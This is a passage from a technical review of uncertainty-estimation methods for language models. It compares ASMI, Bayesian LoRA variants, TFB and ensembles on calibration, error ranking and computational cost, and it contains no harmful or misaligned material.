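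Among the more confident half of answers, those with high Sem-ASMI scores were wrong more often than those with low scores, by 21 percentage points on BabiQA and 12 on CoQA. The gap was largest on TriviaQA, at 28 points, even though the score added nothing to MSP and entropy there. Confidence still varies within the confident half, so a score that only reflects confidence can produce a large gap. The comparison with entropy is therefore essential for judging whether the score adds information.

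### Why a general selector gained nothing

Kim and colleagues also used the logistic model to choose which answers to keep. Adding Sem-ASMI made no detectable difference to the error rate on BabiQA, CoQA or TriviaQA when they kept 70%, 80% or 90% of the answers.

This fits the filtering result if the extra information is mostly about confident answers. A user who rejects 10% to 30% of the answers mainly removes those with low MSP, so ordering the confident ones better makes little difference. The filter, by contrast, keeps only 25% of the answers. The logistic model also gives Sem-ASMI the same weight whether MSP is high or low. Kim and colleagues give a similar explanation, that a single fit averages the confident answers with all the others.

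The small rise in AUROC also fits this, because AUROC compares every wrong answer with every right one, including pairs of confident answers. Kim and colleagues ranked answers by Sem-ASMI alone. Its advantage was greatest when they kept about half the answers and disappeared when they kept nearly all of them.

The score therefore seems more useful to someone who will accept only the safest answers than to someone who wants most questions answered. It also works better alongside entropy than as a replacement for it. When both flagged the same number of BabiQA answers, each caught errors the other missed, and neither caught significantly more.

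### How averaging changes calibration

Adapter methods need the same kind of test, because averaging can improve calibration without improving the ranking of errors. The highest probability in an averaged prediction is never greater than the average of the copies' highest probabilities, and it is lower when the copies disagree about the most likely answer. Averaging therefore tends to reduce the ECE of an overconfident model.

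For example, suppose a model answers 100 two-option questions with a confidence of 0.95 and gets 80 right.

- If averaging lowers every confidence to 0.80, the ECE falls from 0.15 to zero. The AUROC stays at 0.5.
- If averaging lowers confidence to 0.85 on the right answers and 0.60 on the wrong ones, the AUROC rises to 1. The ECE also rises, to 0.24.

*Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking* (Doyle, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of averaging by running the same trained adapter with and without noise. The method, BayesLoRA, gives each component of an adapter one noise level α. Every entry in that component gets Gaussian noise with a variance of α times the entry's square. BayesLoRA learns the noise levels during training and removes components in which the noise is much larger than the entries. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B.

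| Dataset | ECE, ordinary adapter | ECE, BayesLoRA without noise | ECE, average of ten copies | NLL, without noise | NLL, average of ten copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WG-S | 0.298 | 0.293 | 0.206 | 2.78 | 1.45 |
| WG-M | 0.206 | 0.222 | 0.145 | 1.11 | 0.74 |
| ARC-C | 0.290 | 0.307 | 0.175 | 2.99 | 1.43 |
| ARC-E | 0.131 | 0.128 | 0.080 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| OBQA | 0.126 | 0.154 | 0.094 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
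| BoolQ | 0.032 | 0.097 | 0.069 | 0.49 | 0.38 |

Averaging reduced BayesLoRA's ECE on every dataset and changed accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points. Without noise at test time, BayesLoRA was no better calibrated overall than an ordinary adapter. In BLoB and DALorRA, by contrast, training with noise brought much of the improvement. On BoolQ, even the averaged version of BayesLoRA was worse calibrated than the ordinary adapter.

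Doyle and colleagues don't report AUROC or compare BayesLoRA with temperature scaling, so we can't tell whether averaging did more than lower the model's confidence. Some very confident mistakes certainly remained, because BayesLoRA's NLL on WG-S was 1.45, more than twice the 0.69 it would get by giving both answers equal probability.

NLL can roughly indicate whether an improvement goes beyond calibration. When Shi and colleagues applied TFB to Llama-3.1-8B on their combined datasets, ECE fell sharply but NLL fell by only 0.01. Lowering every confidence by 0.047, the original ECE, would have reduced NLL by about as much without separating right from wrong answers any better.

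### Adapter methods against temperature scaling

An adapter method that has a lower NLL than temperature scaling at the same accuracy may have learned something about individual questions. Lin and colleagues made this comparison with Llama-2-7B.

| Dataset | Temperature scaling, ECE | Laplace-LoRA, ECE | BLoB, ECE | Bayesian-LoRA, ECE | Temperature scaling, NLL | Laplace-LoRA, NLL | BLoB, NLL | Bayesian-LoRA, NLL |
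|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WG-S | 0.128 | 0.078 | 0.094 | 0.049 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| WG-M | 0.063 | 0.048 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| ARC-C | 0.046 | 0.075 | 0.096 | 0.092 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| ARC-E | 0.047 | 0.034 | 0.036 | 0.053 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| OBQA | 0.072 | 0.035 | 0.038 | 0.057 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| BoolQ | 0.025 | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.021 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.29 |

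Laplace-LoRA and BLoB each had a lower NLL than temperature scaling on all six datasets. They also had a lower ECE on every dataset except ARC-C, where temperature scaling had the lowest ECE of any method. Bayesian-LoRA had a lower NLL than temperature scaling on four datasets and a lower ECE on a different set of four.

Laplace-LoRA provides the fairest comparison because, like temperature scaling, it starts from an ordinary trained adapter. The two methods' accuracies differed by at most half a percentage point on every dataset except ARC-C. Laplace-LoRA's NLL was 0.01 to 0.05 lower. Better ranking could explain part of this gain, but Laplace-LoRA's ECE was usually lower too, so better calibration may explain all of it.

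BLoB and Bayesian-LoRA train different adapters, which are often more accurate. On OBQA, for example, both got about 82% of the questions right, compared with 78% for temperature scaling. Higher accuracy lowers NLL even if the confidence scores are no better at identifying errors.

Some of the advantages disappeared on unfamiliar subjects. After training on OBQA, BLoB had a higher NLL than temperature scaling on all four groups of MMLU subjects. Its NLL on health questions was 1.94, against 1.36 for temperature scaling and 1.39 for guessing. Laplace-LoRA was slightly better than temperature scaling on computer science and engineering, about equal on health and slightly worse on law. Bayesian-LoRA beat temperature scaling on all four groups. On the more familiar questions of ARC-E, however, its NLL was 0.80, against 0.66 for temperature scaling.

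Temperature scaling may have been a weak baseline in Lin and colleagues' language-modelling test. On WikiText-2, a collection of encyclopedia articles, temperature scaling raised NLL from 1.75 to 1.77, while Bayesian-LoRA lowered it to 1.66. A temperature of 1 leaves the predictions unchanged, so a temperature fitted to similar text should rarely make them worse. Beating this baseline is therefore weaker evidence for Bayesian-LoRA than beating a well-fitted temperature would be.

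Lin and colleagues argue that better calibration helps a model skip questions it is likely to get wrong. A lower ECE alone doesn't show this, because a user might still reject the answers in the same order. Their main measures are accuracy, ECE and NLL, which don't test this benefit directly.

There is little direct evidence on whether the estimates rank errors better than ordinary confidence does. The AUROCs for BLoB, TFB and DALorRA on trivia questions were reported without an ordinary adapter for comparison. BaLoRA's test on crystals used a model that outputs a single number, so there was no ordinary confidence to compare with the spread of its predictions. UAT-LITE, which changes attention instead of an adapter, improved calibration, but the improvement disappeared after temperature scaling.

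### Disagreement between reward models

An older paper, *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022), directly tested whether fine-tuned models disagree more when they are wrong. It studied reward models, which are language models fine-tuned to give higher scores to text that people prefer. Developers use these scores to train other models, so errors in the scores can train those models to produce bad text.

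Gleave and Irving made each ensemble from copies of one pretrained model. The models they used had about 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They gave each copy a new random final layer and fine-tuned the whole network on people's choices between two summaries. Each copy trained on a different random half of the choices.

The ensemble's averaged probabilities were well calibrated, but disagreement between its members didn't help with active learning. At each step, one of 16 random pairs of summaries was chosen for labeling, until there were 4,096 labels. Choosing the pair with the highest variance between members was not significantly better than choosing at random.

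This failure could have come from how they chose examples, so they also tested the disagreement itself. They trained one reward model on the full dataset and treated its probabilities as the truth. They then trained ensembles on a smaller set of pairs, with labels drawn from those probabilities. This let them measure each prediction's error as its KL divergence from the true probabilities, which separates the ensemble's mistakes from uncertainty due to differences in people's preferences.

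The Spearman correlation between the variance of the members' predictions and this error was 0.25 for an ensemble of three and at most 0.36 for an ensemble of 42. Gleave and Irving square 0.36 to conclude that disagreement explained at most 13% of the variance in error, but because Spearman correlation compares ranks, that figure applies to the ranks of the errors, not their sizes. Disagreement was only a weak guide to error, even though the average predictions were well calibrated.

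They suspected that the members were too similar because all of them started from the same pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs few labels because it stays close to that model, but this also limits how much the members can differ. They suggested pretraining several models but didn't test whether this would help.

Later experiments with other kinds of models fit this explanation. The members of Wang and colleagues' LoRA ensembles evidently made many of the same mistakes. In Coscia and colleagues' test on crystals, disagreement among the members of a LoRA ensemble predicted error about as weakly as it had in Gleave and Irving's work.

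Gabetni and colleagues' image classifiers show the effect of separate pretraining more directly. On unfamiliar images, separately pretrained models disagreed about twice as much as copies of one model with different heads, but their averaged confidence was no better at detecting those images.

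## Measured costs in computation, memory and access

A score that adds only a little to ordinary confidence is worth using only if it costs little. Researchers often call a method cheap because it adds few parameters, but a user may care about any of four costs:

- training or set-up time, which the developer pays once
- stored parameters
- peak memory, which determines what hardware can run the method
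- time per answer, which users pay with every question

A method that uses little of one resource can use a lot of another. A checkpoint ensemble, for example, saves three snapshots of an adapter during one training run. This adds almost no training time, but each question takes about three times as long to answer.

### Why few parameters don't mean fast answers

Noise that changes the first layer's output also changes the input to every later layer, so each perturbed copy needs its own forward pass. For a model with 7 billion parameters, a pass takes roughly 14 billion arithmetic operations per token, whether the copy differs from the original in 520 random numbers or 2 million.

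At 16-bit precision, ScalaBL's extra parameters take up about 3 MB less than BLoB's, on a model of roughly 15 GB. The saving matters mainly to someone who stores many adapters, and it doesn't reduce the number of passes through the model.

Running the copies one after another takes about as much peak memory as running a single model. Running them in parallel is faster, but the GPU then has to hold the intermediate results of all the copies at once. Lin and colleagues list the peak memory for training an ensemble of three models as three times that for a single model. Training three LoRA adapters in turn on one frozen model can avoid this increase.

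### The costs side by side

In this table, "×" means a multiple of the baseline, which is an ordinary adapter for Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, writing a single answer for Qwen3-4B, and a single network for ViT-B/16. An asterisk marks a count of forward passes, which isn't comparable with a measured time.

| Method | Model | Copies per answer | Training or set-up time | Added parameters | Time per answer |
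|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of three adapters | Llama-2-7B | 3 | 3× | 9.0 million | 3× |
| Laplace-LoRA | Llama-2-7B | none | 1.12× | 5.0 million | 4.36× |
| Laplace-LoRA, last layer only | Llama-2-7B | none | 1.05× | 0.36 million | 1.9× |
| BLoB | Llama-2-7B | 4 | 1.11× | 2.1 million | 6.3× |
| Bayesian-LoRA | Llama-2-7B | 4 | 1.23× | 0.42 million | 2.79× |
| TFB | Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 0.14× to 1.32×, after training | 1 | 10 passes* |
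| ScalaBL | Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | one training run | 912 | 10 passes* |
| DALorRA | Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | one training run | 520 | 10 passes* |
| TokUR | Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | none | 0 | one answer and 5 passes* |
| ASMI | Qwen3-4B | 40 | none | 0 | 1.5× to 3.3× |
| Semantic Entropy | Qwen3-4B | 10 sampled answers | none | 0 | 2.1× to 2.9× |
| Hydra Ensembles | ViT-B/16 (87 million parameters) | 3 | three fine-tuning runs | 30 million | 1.07× (16-bit) or 2.6× (32-bit) |
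| Deep ensemble | ViT-B/16 | 3 | 3× | 173 million | 3.0× |

Lin and colleagues timed all the methods in the Llama-2-7B rows on WG-M, so these rows give the fairest comparison. Even here, the number of copies doesn't explain the differences. Four full passes should take about four times as long as one, but BLoB took 6.3 times as long and Bayesian-LoRA only 2.79 times. Drawing the random numbers takes little computation compared with a pass through the model, so the gap probably comes from how each program builds and batches its copies. A better implementation of BLoB might close much of it.

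BLoB's calibration results in the same paper use ten copies, so they require more than the 6.3-fold time. If the time grows in proportion to the number of copies, ten copies would take about 16 times as long as an ordinary adapter.

Laplace-LoRA uses no random copies in this comparison, but it is slower than Bayesian-LoRA because it needs gradients for every prediction. Although it trains no extra parameters, it stores about 5 million numbers that describe the curvature. Applying the approximation only to the last layer cut the time from 4.36× to 1.9×. On WG-M, this version was about as well calibrated as the full one, with an ECE of 0.038 and an NLL of 0.56. Temperature scaling reached an ECE of 0.063 and an NLL of 0.58 with a single pass, so the extra time produced a fairly small improvement. The checkpoint ensemble was less worthwhile, with an ECE of 0.228 for three times the computation,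 compared with 0.249 for one ordinary adapter.

### The set-up cost of TFB

TFB involves no training, but its search for the right amount of noise takes time. The cost hardly depends on the size of the training set, because the search always uses 500 examples. Shi and colleagues timed it for Llama-3.1-8B on one A100 GPU, processing up to 12 examples at a time:

| Dataset | Training an ordinary adapter | Training BLoB | TFB search | Ordinary training and TFB search |
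|---|---|---|---|---|
| WG-S | 338 s | 371 s | 446 s | 784 s |
| ARC-C | 632 s | 685 s | 599 s | 1,231 s |
| ARC-E | 1,238 s | 1,360 s | 540 s | 1,778 s |
| WG-M | 1,339 s | 1,476 s | 441 s | 1,780 s |
| OBQA | 2,692 s | 3,257 s | 487 s | 3,179 s |
| BoolQ | 6,489 s | 7,251 s | 908 s | 7,397 s |

Shi and colleagues compare TFB's search alone with BLoB's whole training run, which is fair for someone who already has an adapter. Someone starting from scratch has to train one first, which makes the total time longer than BLoB's on five of the six datasets. In TFB's favor, Shi and colleagues point out that BLoB's times leave out the extra runs needed to tune its settings.

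TFB saves memory more reliably because it computes no gradients. Processing four examples at a time on BoolQ, it needed 16 GB, while BLoB needed 31 GB. On WG-S it needed about 10 GB, which is less than the 16 GB that 8 billion parameters would take in 16-bit form. The researchers must have stored the weights more compactly, so these figures can't be compared with those for models in 16-bit form.

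### Perturbing only the later layers

ASMI can avoid some of the repeated work because it masks heads in one layer. The layers before it produce the same output in every copy, so the program runs them once and stores the result. Let C_pre be the cost of these earlier layers, C_suf the cost of the masked layer and everything after it, and S the number of masks. The cost then falls from

S × (C_pre + C_suf) to C_pre + S × C_suf

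In the 36-layer Qwen3 models, ASMI masks the 23rd layer. The program runs 22 layers once and the remaining 14 layers 40 times, so the cost compared with a single scoring pass is

(22 + 14 × 40) / 36 ≈ 16

Without the shortcut, it would be 40. For the 32-layer Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, the result is about 17. The saving in a 36-layer model can't exceed a factor of 36/14, or about 2.6, however many masks one adds.

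Masking a later layer, with only four layers left to repeat, would reduce the computation for 40 masks to about 5.3 scoring passes. But masking near that depth made Sem-ASMI worse at detecting errors on CoQA. Covering every pair of heads would require 410 masks, or about 160 scoring passes of computation.

The same shortcut could make some adapter methods much faster. With noise in only the last of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers, TFB was about as well calibrated on the combined question sets as with noise in every adapted layer. Ten copies could then share one run of the first 31 layers, so they would take (31 + 10) / 32, or about 1.3 passes, plus the extra runs of the output layer. This would remove most of the computation that averaging adds, but the result is for calibration and may not hold for error ranking.

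TokUR can't save much this way, because it adds noise to the query and key matrices of every layer. Its five samples require about five complete scoring passes over the answer, fewer than ASMI's 16. But TokUR is meant for long solutions, so each pass may cover far more text.

### Masking heads or sampling more answers

Semantic Entropy, which groups ten sampled answers by meaning, is the natural baseline for ASMI. Kim and colleagues timed both methods with Qwen3-4B on 200 questions per dataset, using part of an H100 GPU. The table shows the median time per question.

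| Step | CoQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the original answer | 4.14 s | 0.75 s |
| ASMI: scoring with 40 masks in parallel | 2.21 s | 1.74 s |
| ASMI: scoring with 40 masks in turn | 5.17 s | 2.34 s |
| Semantic Entropy: sampling ten answers | 4.41 s | 1.28 s |
| Semantic Entropy: grouping the answers | 0.18 s | 0.13 s |
| Total, Sem-ASMI with parallel masks | 6.35 s | 2.48 s |
| Total, Semantic Entropy | 8.73 s | 2.16 s |

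Sem-ASMI was 27% faster than Semantic Entropy on CoQA and 15% slower on SQuAD. It was faster on CoQA only because the masks ran in parallel; applying them one at a time would have brought the total time to 9.31 seconds. The adaptive version of ASMI also needs ten sampled answers, so it was slower than Semantic Entropy on both datasets. Peak memory was between 8.3 and 9.3 GB for all the methods.

ASMI's 16 scoring passes take only a few seconds because the answer already exists. A GPU can process all the answer's tokens at once, whereas writing an answer requires a separate step for each token. However, ASMI does more arithmetic than sampling. On CoQA, the typical prompt has 490 tokens and the typical answer has 4, so scoring them 16 times is equivalent to passing about 8,000 tokens through the whole model. Sampling ten answers would take about 5,000 if the model reread the prompt each time,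 and the samples can share most of the work on the prompt. ASMI's speed therefore depends on spare computing power for parallel work. Its advantage could disappear on a busy server, which may have little to spare.

The CoQA result also seems to depend on how the model generates text. Kim and colleagues attribute ASMI's advantage on CoQA to longer inputs, but longer inputs also slow masking, and the bigger difference is in generation time. Generating an answer took 4.14 seconds on CoQA, where the median answer has 4 tokens, and 0.75 seconds on SQuAD, where it has 18. Perhaps the base model kept writing after the CoQA answer and the software discarded the rest. If so, stopping it sooner would make Semantic Entropy much faster.

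ASMI adds information mainly about confident answers, so a user could also save time by running it only on the more confident half. On CoQA, this would reduce the average time from 6.35 to about 5.25 seconds.

### Hydra Ensembles' near-single-model speed

Gabetni and colleagues report that Hydra Ensembles takes 1.07 times as long as a single model, while a deep ensemble takes three times as long. Both figures are for an image classifier running in 16-bit arithmetic on four images at a time.

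| ViT-B/16 on ImageNet | 16-bit, full test | 32-bit, full test | Multiply-adds | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 23.1 s | 31.3 s | 17.6 billion | 87 million |
| Single pruned model | 13.2 s | 28.5 s | 15.5 billion | 77 million |
| Hydra Ensembles, three members | 24.6 s | 82.4 s | 46.2 billion | 116 million |
| Deep ensemble, three members | 69.1 s | 94.4 s | 52.7 billion | 260 million |

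Hydra Ensembles does 2.6 times as much computation as a single model and, in 32-bit arithmetic, takes 2.6 times as long. The slowdown is much smaller in 16-bit arithmetic, which Gabetni and colleagues attribute to specialised GPU hardware and a fast attention algorithm.

The 16-bit comparison doesn't seem quite fair. Pruning removes 12% of the arithmetic but reduces the time by 43% in 16-bit arithmetic and only 9% in 32-bit. The unpruned model may have used slower attention code in the 16-bit test. Hydra Ensembles takes 1.9 times as long as the pruned single model. A deep ensemble with equally fast code might also take much less than 69 seconds.

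The savings are clearer in storage and pretraining. Hydra Ensembles has fewer than half as many parameters as the deep ensemble and needs only one pretrained model. Pretraining each of the deep ensemble's three models took 90 passes through 13 million images. None of these timings involves generating text, so they don't show how fast a language model built this way would be.

### How many copies are enough

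The number of random copies needed depends on whether the user wants a better averaged probability or a measure of disagreement among the copies. An average needs fairly few copies to stabilize. In Lin and colleagues' test on WikiText-2, Bayesian-LoRA had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.0151 with one random copy and 0.0141 with two, compared with 0.0148 for an ordinary adapter. Adding the second copy reduced negative log-likelihood (NLL) from 1.71 to 1.66, but each prediction then took about 1.5 times as long as with an ordinary adapter.

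Bayesian-LoRA can also run once with its average weights, which takes no longer than running an ordinary adapter. A single run can't measure disagreement, but it may keep some of the calibration benefit, as DALorRA's single run did.

Increasing Hydra Ensembles from three members to five raised its running time at 16-bit precision by 71%, from 24.6 to 42.0 seconds, but barely improved its results. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 80.9% to 81.2%, and the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images stayed at 0.863.

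Disagreement is harder to estimate because it is a kind of variance. When the noise is weak, mutual information is roughly proportional to the variance of the copies' predictions. With S copies, the estimate averages (S − 1)/S of the true value, which is 80% for five copies and 97.5% for 40. This bias shrinks every score by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

Random error affects how questions are ranked by uncertainty. If the predictions for a two-option question are normally distributed, the variance estimated from S copies of the model has a standard deviation of √(2/(S − 1)) as a share of the true variance. That is 71% with five copies, 47% with ten and 23% with 40. Scores for long answers can be steadier because they combine many tokens, especially if the noise differs at each token. For a one-word answer, five or ten copies may not be enough to rank questions reliably.

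This fits BaLoRA's results on crystals, where disagreement among 100 predictions tracked error better than disagreement among 10. It also helps explain why ASMI uses 40 masks, while most adapter methods average over ten or fewer copies. An earlier version of ASMI used 16 masks and switched off each head with a probability of 0.10, so on average about six of the 32 heads were never switched off in any mask.

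### The largest models tested

Among these methods, the random adapters ScalaBL and BLoB were tested on the largest model, Qwen2.5-32B. Their benefit over an ordinary adapter was already much smaller there than at 7 billion parameters. The independent test of TokUR included Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters. Kim and colleagues tested ASMI on models of up to 8 billion parameters.

Lin and colleagues tested Bayesian-LoRA on Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose weights take up about 60 GB in 16-bit form. The model uses only a tenth of its weights for each token, so a pass requires about as much arithmetic as a pass through a 3-billion-parameter model. They conclude that the overhead remains negligible at this scale. That is true of the added parameters, but they measured time and memory on the much smaller Llama-2-7B. Each additional copy of a larger model still requires another pass, which takes more computation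 as the model grows.

### Access to the model

All the perturbation methods need access to the model's internals. Adapter methods need weights that the user can load, train or add noise to. TokUR changes the pretrained weights directly. ASMI switches off individual attention heads and reads the probabilities of many possible tokens for each mask.

People who use a closed model through its interface usually receive only the text, and sometimes the probabilities of a few tokens, so they can't apply these methods themselves. The company that runs the model could apply them and return a score with each answer. Users can still sample several answers and, if the interface provides probabilities, compute MSP or perplexity.

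The evidence on resource use and benefits comes from benchmarks, not from products with real users. Kim and colleagues' "deployment payoff" analysis measures errors among Qwen3-4B's answers to existing question sets. Lin and colleagues suggest using low confidence to decide when to call a larger model, but they don't test such a system. Its savings would depend on how often it called the larger model and how much computation it used to run several copies of the smaller one for every question.
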